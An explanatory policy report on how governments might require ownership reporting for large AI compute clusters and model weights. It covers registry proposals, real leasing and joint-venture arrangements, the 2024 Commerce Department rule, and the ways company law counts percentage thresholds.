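# Ownership reporting thresholds for frontier AI compute and model weights

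## Why governments want to know who owns large AI compute and model weights

Ownership reporting rules require a company to tell a government who owns it, or who owns an asset it holds. Listed companies and banks have been subject to such rules for decades. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the hardware that trains them, the rules would cover very large groups of AI chips and the files that make up a trained model.

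### Compute, clusters and weights

The word "compute" can mean the hardware that runs AI or the number of arithmetic operations that the hardware performs. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, rather than the car's speed. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 of these chips about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice.

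A computing cluster is a large number of AI chips joined by fast networking so that they can work on one training run. The run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, or adapt it for far less than the original training cost. Unlike a cluster, which fills a building and draws power from a grid, weights are a file. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that once a developer has published the weights, nobody can cut off access to them.

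Regulators look at compute because it roughly predicts what a model can do. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, but practical skills improve less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given skill about every nine months. For these reasons, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a filter for deciding where officials should look more closely, not as a measure of danger.

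### Who holds the supply

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chip sales. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and Chinese companies together have just over 5%. The largest sites are also few. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI counted just over 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, with computing capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide.

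Price largely explains why few companies own large amounts of AI compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and it rents nearly all of its hardware. Few companies can afford to spend that much, and four of the five large owners recover part of the cost by renting chips to others.

These figures are estimates based on a loose definition of ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, using company disclosures, analysts' work and press reports. Some of the compute it attributes to a technology company may belong partly to outside investors through a joint venture, as with some of xAI's data centres. The estimates are adequate for analysis, but an official who has to serve an order on the owner of a particular cluster needs to know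 exactly who that owner is.

### Which assets, who files, and whom the filing names

A reporting rule involves three separate choices. The size trigger is the amount of compute above which a cluster or model must be reported. The filer is the person or company legally required to submit the report. The named owners are the people or companies that the filer must identify in it. People debating these rules confuse the three, partly because "threshold" usually means an amount of compute in AI policy and a percentage of shares in company law.

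The registry that McKernon and colleagues propose shows that deciding which models to report is separate from deciding which owners to name. Its main size trigger is 10^26 operations of training compute, with alternatives for models that use at least 10^14 tokens of training data (the word fragments that a language model reads) or run with at least 10^12 active parameters. The compute trigger drops to 10^23 operations for models trained on high-risk material such as biological sequence data. The developer, which must be a legally recognisable entity, files the report and is the only owner it must name. If a government cut the trigger tenfold, it could learn of many more models but would still not learn who the developers' shareholders are. Requiring developers to name every shareholder with more than 5% would not bring in projects just under the trigger.

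The same model can fall above or below the compute threshold depending on what officials count. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final main training run, but the European Union's AI Act also counts the operations used for later adjustments and for generating synthetic training data.

A duty to file is registration, which requires a company to tell the state certain facts. Licensing goes further by requiring the company to get permission before it proceeds, which the state can refuse. McKernon and colleagues want to keep licensing out of a model registry for now because they think safety tests for AI are too immature to determine who may proceed. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would penalise commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, so that a government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure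 for Transformative AI Governance*, calls this an "off-switch". A registration that the state can suspend functions partly like a licence, although no developer has to pass a test to register.

### Four kinds of owner in one example

Lawyers use several terms for the people behind a company, and an invented example shows how they differ. Northgate Compute holds title to a cluster. Harrow Holdings owns 70% of Northgate's shares. The share register lists the other 30% under Brook Nominees, which holds them for Ms Ruiz, who receives the dividends and tells Brook how to vote. Pell Group owns all of Harrow and all of Tarn Models, a developer that trains models on Northgate's cluster and keeps the resulting weights. Pell is a listed company with thousands of small shareholders, none of whom controls it.

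| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | The person or company whose name is on the title or register | Northgate, for the cluster; Brook, for the 30% stake |
| Beneficial owner | The person who enjoys or directs the interest, whoever's name is on the record | Ms Ruiz, for the 30% stake |
| Affiliate | A person that controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with another | Harrow, Pell and Tarn are affiliates of Northgate |
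| Ultimate parent | The company at the top of the chain | Pell |

Some laws reserve "beneficial owner" for individuals. Under those laws, Pell could not be one. A filer would have to look for individuals behind it and might find none whose stake is large enough to matter. Ms Ruiz is not an affiliate of Northgate on these facts, because her 30% gives her no control while Harrow holds 70%. A side agreement that let her veto the budget or appoint the chief executive could change that.

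### Four purposes, four lists of names

Governments have at least four reasons to collect ownership information, and no single list of names serves them all.

The simplest reason is to find who is accountable for a model. Someone harmed by the model, or a regulator with an order to deliver, needs a legal entity and its address. In the example, that entity is Tarn. Hadfield argues that this is all anyone needs, because companies name an agent to accept legal papers when they register, so claimants have no reason to look for shareholders. She makes this argument while proposing similar registration for AI agents, systems that act on their own over long periods. AI Frontiers, a newsletter that followed up an August 2026 workshop she co-hosted, also proposes identifiers so that people can trace harm by an AI agent to a responsible party.

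Her argument holds as long as the registered entity can pay a judgment or obey an order. If Tarn has the weights but no money, a judgment against it is worth little, and the claimant will want to pursue Pell. Hadfield acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that an AI agent with legal personality would need assets or insurance to satisfy claims. The list for this purpose therefore consists of the developer, its agent and perhaps a parent with funds, but not Ms Ruiz.

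To detect foreign control, officials need to know whether someone abroad can direct the cluster or obtain the weights. They therefore need to identify the ultimate parent and anyone who can appoint directors, block decisions or instruct a shareholder how to vote. Total foreign ownership is a poor guide to control, because foreign pension funds might together hold 40% of Pell in stakes too small to influence it, while Ms Ruiz might take instructions from a foreign ministry. Ownership lists also don't show who rents compute. Epoch AI's 5% figure for Chinese companies excludes chips they rent in other countries and any they smuggle in.

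The usefulness of labeling an owner "foreign" also depends on the country. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, citing an Oxford University report, counts 87 AI computing hubs run by American companies, 39 by companies based in China and six by European ones. In most of the world, then, the owner of a large cluster will almost always be foreign, and nearly every filing would carry the same label. Governments there need to know which country the owner is from and which people control it.

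Governments concerned about concentration of power need to know about large investors as well as controlling owners. The technology commentator Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, describes the large and growing stakes that the biggest technology companies hold in OpenAI and Anthropic, none of which is controlling. He is sure that the investors stop short of control only because larger stakes would raise alarms, but this is his opinion and he does not document it. A shareholder register might not show Amazon's investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, or Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI, which traded compute for a share of profits. Amazon is also one of the two main suppliers of Anthropic's compute, according to Epoch AI.

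A competition authority would want to know a developer's minority investors, lenders with conversion rights and major suppliers, and to check whether the same names appear at rival developers. It would also want to know who uses large amounts of compute, since those users may not own it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, almost none of which it owned.

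People who are hiding a project do not file ownership reports. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) still expect registration to help, by separating developers who comply from those who avoid even a light duty and so deserve a closer look. That works only if officials have another way to notice developers who don't register. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed tracking the data centres that could efficiently produce frontier models and requiring identity checks on customers who use large amounts of compute (CNAS, 2023).

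It is useful for governments to know the names of site operators, their big customers and their affiliates. Affiliates matter because one owner can split a project among sister companies that each stay below the size threshold. Pell could put half its chips in Northgate and half in a new subsidiary, and two filings that named only the legal owners would look unrelated. Watching the biggest sites is not enough. If about 60 data centres hold 27% of deployed compute, nearly three quarters is elsewhere, though it is unclear from this figure how much of the rest is in clusters large enough for a frontier training run.

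### What the registry proposals would collect

The best-known plans for registering AI models would gather very little of this information. In their 2023 proposal, Hadfield and colleagues would have governments set a size threshold slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers of larger models would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal. Hadfield and colleagues want officials to learn who is responsible for these models and to enforce export controls better, but their list of disclosures does not include owners. An export control officer would know the developer's name but would have to find the parent company by other means.

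A year later, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the idea in the most detail. Developers would have to provide information including a legal business name, a business registration or tax number, a legal structure, an address and an emergency contact. One entry asks for the name of the "developer/owner", without distinguishing between the two. Ownership structure, parent company and foreign ownership percentage are on a separate list of optional items, which McKernon and colleagues call less vital or less practical to share.

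Their reason is that a registry should collect only what it clearly needs, so that it does not slow developers or provoke them into resisting. That worry is fair, but they also observe that registries in other industries sometimes record affiliations and sources of funding so that regulators can spot undue influence, and they list catching export control violations as a benefit of the registry they propose. For that purpose, a parent company's name looks at least as useful as a tax number, and it takes the filer about as much effort to provide.

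Timing also limits the plan. Developers would register a model only before releasing it to the public, so a model kept for internal use would never appear in the registry. After registering a model, developers would check its entry twice a year, whereas a 2024 federal proposal called for quarterly reports.

The registries that already existed in 2024 also collected little information about owners, according to the same paper. China's collects the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment. The European Union's register of high-risk systems is mainly a contact directory. The exception the paper identifies is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of certain powerful models to report on the ownership of model weights. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

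Hadfield returned to the subject in February 2026 with a narrow proposal. Developers would disclose, only to the government, a model's compute, data and parameters, the sources of its training data, the tests they ran, and what they know about its capabilities and risks. Her short history of registration mentions that medieval guilds and early trading companies kept records of their members and owners, but she does not propose ownership records for AI. She wants the state to be able to see which models exist and what they can do. Officials who also wanted to know who owns the developer would have to rely on ordinary business registration or a separate ownership rule, like the one New York has since written for frontier developers.

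## Owning, holding, running and using a cluster or a model

Northgate Compute, the invented company in the previous section, held title to a whole cluster. With real clusters, one company often owns the building, another owns the chips, and a third runs both for remote customers. A government has to decide which of these companies counts as the "owner" before it can choose an ownership threshold. Model weights add another problem, because lawyers have not settled whether anyone can own weights the way a company owns a chip.

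### Rights over a cluster

"Ownership" of a cluster can cover at least six rights, and a different party can hold each one.

| Right | What its holder can do | Why officials might want the name |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | Sell them, or move them once any lease ends | The holder could send the hardware abroad |
| Title to the building | Sell or let the site | The holder decides who occupies it next |
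| Lease | Keep the building or chips for a fixed term, in return for rent | The tenant usually has physical possession |
| Operation | Control logins, install software, stop a job, cut the power | The operator can carry out an order to stop |
| Use of capacity | Run jobs on the machines, usually over a network | The user may be training a model |
| A lender's security | Seize the chips or building if the borrower defaults | The lender may become the next owner |

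An official who wants to halt a training run at short notice needs to reach the operator, because the chips' legal owner might be an investment fund whose staff have no login or physical access to the cluster. An export control officer is more interested in who owns the chips if they might leave the country, and in who uses them if they stay.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Hyperion is a data centre campus that Meta is developing in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, formed a joint venture to own it. According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025), Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta 20%. The two sides share the cost of about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. The listed costs do not include chips, which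 suggests that Meta will supply its own.

*Meta’s Hyperion data centre hits $50bn and splits a town* (Stan, 2026) puts the project's cost at over $50 billion, up from $10 billion less than two years earlier. Meta now plans 5 gigawatts of computing capacity there, according to Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants Draws Scrutiny*.

Meta has only a minority stake in the campus buildings, but it will occupy all of them under leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend. According to Bisnow, big technology companies usually sign data centre leases of at least ten years, so the short term leaves the investors at risk of an empty campus. Meta offset some of that risk with a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If it ends a lease or declines to renew, and certain other conditions hold, it will make a capped cash payment to the venture based on what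 the campus is then worth. Meta also manages the construction and the property.

Meta, which owns 20% of the venture, builds, manages, occupies and uses the site, and bears part of the loss if its value falls. Blue Owl's funds, which own 80%, mainly supply money. If a government required the venture to name everyone with a stake of 25% or more, the venture would have to name Blue Owl's funds but not Meta.

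Louisiana's regulators are already dealing with an applicant that relies on another company for its facts. The utility Entergy Louisiana has applied for approval to build seven more gas plants to serve Hyperion, using forecasts from Meta. In July 2026 an administrative law judge ordered Meta to produce the evidence for its projected investment, jobs and electricity needs, and Biz New Orleans reports that Meta is challenging the order as unnecessary. An ownership rule that required the joint venture to file would create the same problem.

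### The chips that xAI leases

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded and that his rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has a nearly opposite arrangement. It owns the land under its Colossus 2 data centre, while an outside investment vehicle pays only for chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*.

One such vehicle is VCI Asset Holdings 2, a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold particular assets. A fund run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners backs it, and the investment manager Apollo led its lenders. According to *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, Apollo's summary of the deal for investors, the company raised $3.5 billion in debt and $1.9 billion in equity, bought $5.4 billion of chips directly from the manufacturer, and leased them out for five years. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays for tax, insurance and maintenance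 on top of the rent. The chip maker Nvidia also invested in Valor's fund, according to Apollo (2026), so it has an indirect stake in chips it has already sold.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes three leases between Valor and an xAI subsidiary. Together they commit the subsidiary to payments of about $20.2 billion, which SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director, and Valor entities hold 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares.

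Valor's side holds legal title to the chips, but SpaceX's accounts treat them as belonging to its xAI subsidiary. *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, treated the arrangement as a "failed sale leaseback". In an ordinary sale and leaseback, a company sells an asset and then rents it from the buyer. PwC concluded that the xAI subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips, so Valor was in substance a lender, with the chips as collateral. SpaceX therefore records about $9 billion of debt to Valor on its balance sheet. Roytburg says the subsidiary first sold the chips to Valor, whereas Apollo describes a purchase directly from the manufacturer, but in both versions Valor's side has title and xAI has the machines. If a rule required "the owner" to file without defining the term, each side could argue that the other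 should file, Valor's vehicle by citing SpaceX's accounts and SpaceX by citing Valor's title.

Apollo's debt is also first-lien, so the lenders have first claim on the collateral. They have no reason to intervene while the rent is being paid. After a default, they could take the chips, sell them or choose a new tenant, but officials could not identify these lenders in advance from a register that listed only current owners.

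SpaceX then rents capacity at Colossus to other developers, perhaps on some of the same chips. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic access to roughly 325,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for $1.25 billion a month. A few weeks later it agreed to provide Google with about 110,000 for $920 million a month, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic's contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). In the same passage, SpaceX says it is training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. Three competing developers may therefore be using one company's hardware, and one of them, Google, is also a SpaceX shareholder.

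Anthropic leases chips from a similar vehicle. In June 2026 Apollo (2026) announced a $35 billion financing for a platform set up by the chip designer Broadcom. Quartz (2026) explains that a special-purpose company bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying and a sale of the chips did not raise enough, Broadcom would have to repay the holders of certain notes. Broadcom therefore has a large financial exposure to the chips without owning any of them.

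### Who would file

The choice of one word in a reporting rule would decide which of these companies hears from the government.

| If the filer is the... | Hyperion | Colossus 2, for chips leased from Valor |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The joint venture for the buildings; probably Meta for the chips | Valor's special-purpose company |
| Possessor | Meta | The xAI subsidiary |
| Operator | Meta | xAI, now part of SpaceX |
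| User | Meta | xAI, and possibly Anthropic and Google |

At Hyperion, three of the four terms apply to Meta, so a government could word a rule loosely and still reach the right company. At Colossus, each term applies to someone different. A rule for owners would reach a company with no employees who could usefully answer questions, and a rule for users could reach three rival developers, two of which can describe only their own share of the site.

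The operator is the best single choice of filer. It knows the cluster's location, the number of chips and the customers' names, and it can carry out an order. But it may know little about the investors behind the chips. To get the investors' names, a government would have to require the operator to identify the title holder and lenders, and the title holder to identify its own owners. That means two filings for each cluster, a modest burden compared with a $5.4 billion purchase.

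### Rights over model weights

The rights in a set of weights divide in a similar way. A developer may have intellectual property or trade-secret rights in them and can license them to another company. Someone possesses each copy, and a cloud company may host a copy for someone else. A customer who reaches the model through an interface sends and receives text without holding the file.

Hosting is the hardest of these to classify. A cloud company that stores weights for a developer has them on its own disks, but its contract may forbid it to read them, and it may be unable to if the developer encrypts them and keeps the key. Such a host arguably does not possess the weights in the same sense as the developer. But if the host's engineers can read the weights, officials worried about theft need to know about those engineers.

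Unlike chips, weights can be copied. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on one storage drive. The developer may not notice a theft, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, while a stolen chip leaves an empty slot in a rack. A cluster has one location and its chips have one title holder at a time, so a correct filing stays correct until someone sells or moves the hardware. A filing about weights covers only the copies that the filer knows of, and the seller of a model may keep a copy after the sale.

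Developers have several partial legal claims to model weights but no clear title. Copyright protects original human expression, but training sets the weights automatically, so a developer might have copyright in the software around a model but not in the weights. Trade-secret law fits better because it protects valuable information for as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, though publication ends the protection. A licence can restrict what a customer does with a copy, but as a contract it binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer asked to name the owner of its weights could answer that it has a trade secret and some contracts, and that no court has decided whether these amount to property.

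Officials can ask who is able to copy, change, run or delete the weights file, and under which agreement, without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are property. These are questions of fact that a developer's engineers and lawyers can answer.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how a right to use a model differs from a stake in the company that made it. Under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* gives the same terms. Microsoft also has a 27% shareholding, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, and will receive a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030.

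Microsoft's announcement does not mention weights. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, noted that an earlier version of the agreement separated "research IP", meaning confidential methods for developing models, from other intellectual property. Weights and model architectures were not part of research IP, and Microsoft kept rights to them. Lockwood found the distinction unclear, and the companies have since amended the agreement. Microsoft is probably allowed to use the weights in its products, but it is uncertain whether it may keep its own copy, alter it, or train new models from it.

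Other companies run OpenAI's models too. OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud provider. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud, and that in February 2026 Amazon's cloud division became the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI's platform for AI agents. An operator needs a model's weights on the machines in a data centre to serve the model from there, so copies of OpenAI's weights are likely to be in data centres that belong to at least three other companies, all of which compete with OpenAI in AI.

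A percentage threshold would work badly here. At 25%, Microsoft would be reported for its shares, but officials would still not know about its licence. At 30%, Microsoft would not be reported at all. Nothing in the announced terms ties the licence to the shareholding, so Microsoft could apparently sell all its shares and keep its rights in the models until 2032. Google's hosting would not make it reportable at either threshold. Even a full account of who governs OpenAI would not show who has the weights.

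### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They then lose trade-secret protection for the weights and have only the licence terms and any copyright they hold. Users may ignore those terms, and people who get the file from a third party may never have agreed to them.

Anyone could hold the weights of an open model, so asking who possesses them is not useful. Asking who owns them is still useful in a limited way, because the answer shows who trained the model and may be training a larger one. Ownership is harder to establish when a user retrains an open model on new data, which produces a different set of weights that contains most of the original developer's work. Ownership of the new weights depends on a licence and on copyright that may not exist.

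### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

The United States nearly adopted a standing federal rule that would have required developers to report who owns model weights. Section 4.2 of President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, had to report their training plans, who owned and possessed the weights, their security measures and their safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

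Commerce sent a mandatory survey to known developers in January 2024. The Federal Register (2024) published its proposal for a permanent system on 11 September. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information about industries that support national defence. Commerce wanted to know how many American companies could build these models and whether the armed forces could rely on them. Those aims help explain why it showed little interest in shareholders.

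#### What would have triggered a report

Two activities would have required a notification. The first was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The second was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster that had a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training and whose machines were connected by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The networking condition was meant to exclude a warehouse full of unconnected machines.

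The number of H100s needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. American export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000. At 16-bit precision, that means about 1,000 trillion (10^15) operations per second, so it takes about 100,000 H100s to reach the trigger. At 8-bit precision the chip is twice as fast, so it takes about 50,000.

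Commerce did not name a precision, but it excluded "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's rated speed by skipping zeros. Because the test used the theoretical maximum for any kind of operation, a cautious lawyer would have used the 8-bit figure. Without a line in the rule specifying the precision, though, a company with 70,000 H100s could have concluded that it was either above or below the reporting threshold.

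A cluster exactly at the reporting limit could reach the training-run threshold of 10^26 operations in twelve days. A developer with a cluster a tenth of that size would need nearly four months. It would not have to report the cluster, but it would still have to report the training run.

#### Who would have had to file

The three verbs for clusters cover more people than "own" would. Valor's special-purpose company acquires chips, and the xAI subsidiary takes possession of them and develops the cluster. Both might have had to report the same machines, and Commerce would then have had to match the two filings by location. Valor's company could also have argued that it bought chips, which became a cluster only after xAI connected them. At Hyperion only Meta would have filed, because Commerce defined a cluster as computing hardware and the joint venture's budget covers buildings and utilities.

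It would have been unclear whether Anthropic possessed the several hundred thousand GPUs it uses at Colossus, because it uses them under a cloud services contract and Commerce did not define possession. On an ordinary reading, a customer who logs in from elsewhere does not possess the machine. Anthropic would then have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that it conducted there, but nothing if it used the chips only to serve existing models. Export controls on chips raise the same problem when a foreign customer rents computing power instead of buying chips.

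Two gaps in the wording matter more for ownership. The executive order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the draft rule changed this to "coming into possession". A company that had finished its cluster before the rule took effect, and planned no other, could have claimed it had nothing to report, although Commerce's commentary suggests officials meant to include such companies. The wording also left out takeovers. If a foreign investor bought Harrow Holdings, Northgate's majority shareholder in the invented example, Northgate would still have the same cluster and no new activity to report.

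The second gap is that a company organised in another country could hold a cluster in Ohio in its own name without having to report it. Only "covered U.S. persons" had to file, which meant American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Most foreign investors would use an American subsidiary, which would have to file but would not have to mention its parent.

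#### What the filing would have contained

Each quarter, the filer would email Commerce a notice of its activities and of any it planned in the next six months. Officials would send back questions, which the filer would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete response and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A filer with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter and could stop after seven consecutive confirmations.

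Looking six months ahead suits construction projects, which take longer than that to plan. It is less suited to rentals, or to model weights, which can be transferred within hours. A company that signed a lease the day after a notification and received its machines within weeks would not have to report them for almost three months.

One required question covered "the ownership and possession of the model weights". Commerce defined model weights but neither ownership nor possession, and it set no percentage at which a company had to name a shareholder. In the invented example, Tarn Models could have answered truthfully and completely that it owned the weights and kept them on Northgate's cluster, without mentioning Pell Group, which owns all of Tarn. No required question covered ownership of clusters. Officials could have added one, since the list was a minimum and ended with a general heading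 for national security concerns, but a filer reading the rule would not have known to prepare for it.

Leaving shareholders out of the survey saved little work. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the triggers, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 filers, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. Naming a parent company would have added minutes. Tracing every investor in a fund like Valor's could have added much more, and a percentage threshold is one way to limit that search.

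#### The objection about open models

Developers who publish their weights could object that they cannot answer a question about possession, because nobody can list everyone who has downloaded a file. If possession creates duties, students and small companies with a copy might have to report to the government.

The second half of this objection is wrong because the text never made possessing weights a trigger. A student who downloads a model, or a small company that adapts it with modest compute, has neither conducted a training run of 10^26 operations nor acquired a cluster of 50,000 chips. Only the original developer would have had to answer, and it could have stated when and under what licence it published the weights.

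Once a model's weights are published, officials learn almost nothing about who has the model from a filing on who owns them, and questions about protecting the weights no longer serve a purpose. Filings would have been useful mainly before release, while the developer still had the only copies, and the duty to report training runs six months ahead would often have covered that period. A volunteer project is a harder case. Commerce defined "company" to include any organised group of people, including academic institutions, but if hundreds of people in different countries pooled their hardware for one training run, it would be hard to say which of them conducted it or who owned the result. A volunteer project of 10^26 operations would have been very difficult to assemble in 2024, so this was mostly a problem for later versions of the rule.

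#### What became of the rule

Commerce had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the proposal never took effect. Commerce had cited three authorities for it: the revoked order, the Defense Production Act, and an older order that delegates the President's powers under that act. The revocation therefore ended the instruction to survey AI developers but did not by itself remove the statutory power to demand such reports.

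## Percentage thresholds and how ownership is counted

Commerce's 2024 draft covered ownership of model weights but set no percentage at which a shareholder counted as an owner. Many other laws do set one, including New York's rule for frontier developers, which uses 5% and 50%. To apply a percentage, a filer also needs to know what to count, whose stakes to add together, how to treat companies that own other companies, and which date to use. Laws differ on these points, so an investor can be a reportable owner under one 25% rule but not under another.

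### Shares, votes and profits

A share normally carries one vote and an equal claim on profits, so counting shares, votes or profit rights gives the same result. The results can differ when a company issues several classes of share. Suppose a developer has 100 shares. Its founder holds ten of them, with ten votes each, and investors hold the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 10% of the shares but 52.6% of the votes (100 out of 190). A 25% threshold that counts only shares would miss the founder, who can decide any vote that needs a simple majority.

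The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), an anti-money-laundering law, avoids this by covering several measures of ownership. Its *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* counts a person as a beneficial owner if they hold 25% or more of the shares, the voting rights or another ownership interest, including a right to profits or to what is left when the company closes. Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI, which traded compute for a share of profits, might have counted if the share was large enough.

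The United Kingdom's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, which lets ministers review takeovers, tests shares and votes separately. It measures shares by nominal value, the face value set when the company issues them, which can be unrelated to their price. If founders hold a million shares with a nominal value of £1 and an investor holds a million with a nominal value of 1p, the investor has about 1% of the share capital, even if every share pays the same dividend. The investor could then cross the threshold only through its votes.

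### "At least" and "more than"

If a rule covers everyone who holds at least a fraction t of a company, at most 1/t separate direct holders can qualify, because their stakes cannot add up to more than the whole. If the rule covers only those who hold more than t, the maximum is one lower at each of the common thresholds.

| Threshold | Most direct holders at "at least" | Most direct holders at "more than" |
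|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |

The difference between "at least 25%" and "more than 25%" is largest for equal partners. If four founders hold exactly 25% each, they must all be reported under the first threshold, and none of them under the second. The European Union is moving from "more than 25%" to "at least 25%" in a new regulation, according to the law firm KG Legal.

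The difference between "25% or more" and "more than 25%" matters under British company law. A company needs 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, for example to change its constitution. A shareholder with exactly 25% cannot stop the other 75% from passing one, but a shareholder with slightly more can. The thresholds in the National Security and Investment Act correspond to these voting powers. More than 25% is enough to block a special resolution, more than 50% is enough to pass an ordinary one, and 75% or more is enough to pass a special one.

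The 1/t limit applies to each measure separately. Under a rule that counts shares, votes and profits separately, four people could each hold 25% of the shares, four others 25% of the votes, and four more 25% of the profits, so the company would have twelve named owners. Such a company would be very unusual, but a developer with founders' shares, ordinary shares and profit-sharing contracts could easily have more than four named owners.

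### Whose stakes to add together

Aggregation means adding several owners' stakes before comparing the total with the threshold. The US *Williams Act* (1968), which introduced ownership reports for investors in listed companies, treats a partnership, syndicate or other group formed to acquire, hold or sell a company's securities as one person. If four funds with 3% each agree to buy together, their stakes, which would otherwise be counted separately, count as a single 12% stake.

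American sanctions law adds together the stakes of sanctioned owners, even if the owners are unconnected. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of "blocked" persons, with whom Americans generally may not do business. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it. Before August 2014, OFAC had informally advised that it did not add separate owners' stakes in this way, according to White & Case's *OFAC Issues Revised Guidance*. A company in which two blocked investors hold 25% each has therefore counted as blocked only since that month.

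The British act goes furthest in attributing one person's stake to another. Its first schedule treats relatives, companies in the same group and people who coordinate their influence over a company as each holding everything the others hold. If five siblings own 6% each, all five count as holding 30%, although the table above gives three as the maximum number of people who can hold over 25%. The schedule also attributes a nominee's stake to the person it is held for, so in the Northgate example, Brook Nominees' 30% would count as Ms Ruiz's and Brook would have nothing.

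A government worried about foreign influence will miss investors who coordinate without leaving evidence if it combines stakes only when the holders have an agreement. If it instead combined the stakes of every investor from one country, as OFAC does with blocked persons, it would treat unrelated pension funds as a single owner.

### Options, convertible debt and the date

An ownership percentage depends heavily on how a rule treats convertible debt and options (rights to buy shares later). Suppose a developer has 80 million shares, an investor holds notes that convert into 20 million more, and employees hold options over another 20 million. The notes give the investor no stake if the rule counts only existing shares, 20% if it treats the notes as converted, and about 16.7% if it also treats the options as exercised.

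| Method | Sum | Investor's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the notes until they convert | 0 ÷ 80 | 0% |
| Convert the notes and exercise all options | 20 ÷ 120 | 16.7% |
| Convert only this investor's notes | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| Add the new shares to the investor's holding but not to the company's total | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% |

The last method overstates the stake, but a filer could adopt it in good faith if the rule specified only the numerator. Start-ups often issue notes that convert into shares at the price of a future funding round, so nobody can calculate the holder's percentage until that round takes place.

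Congress partly dealt with this by requiring investors who reported under the Williams Act to disclose more than a percentage. They also had to state how many further shares they had a right to acquire, and describe their options, loan arrangements and guarantees involving the company's securities. These disclosures give officials the facts even where the percentage is debatable, but only for investors who have already crossed the threshold.

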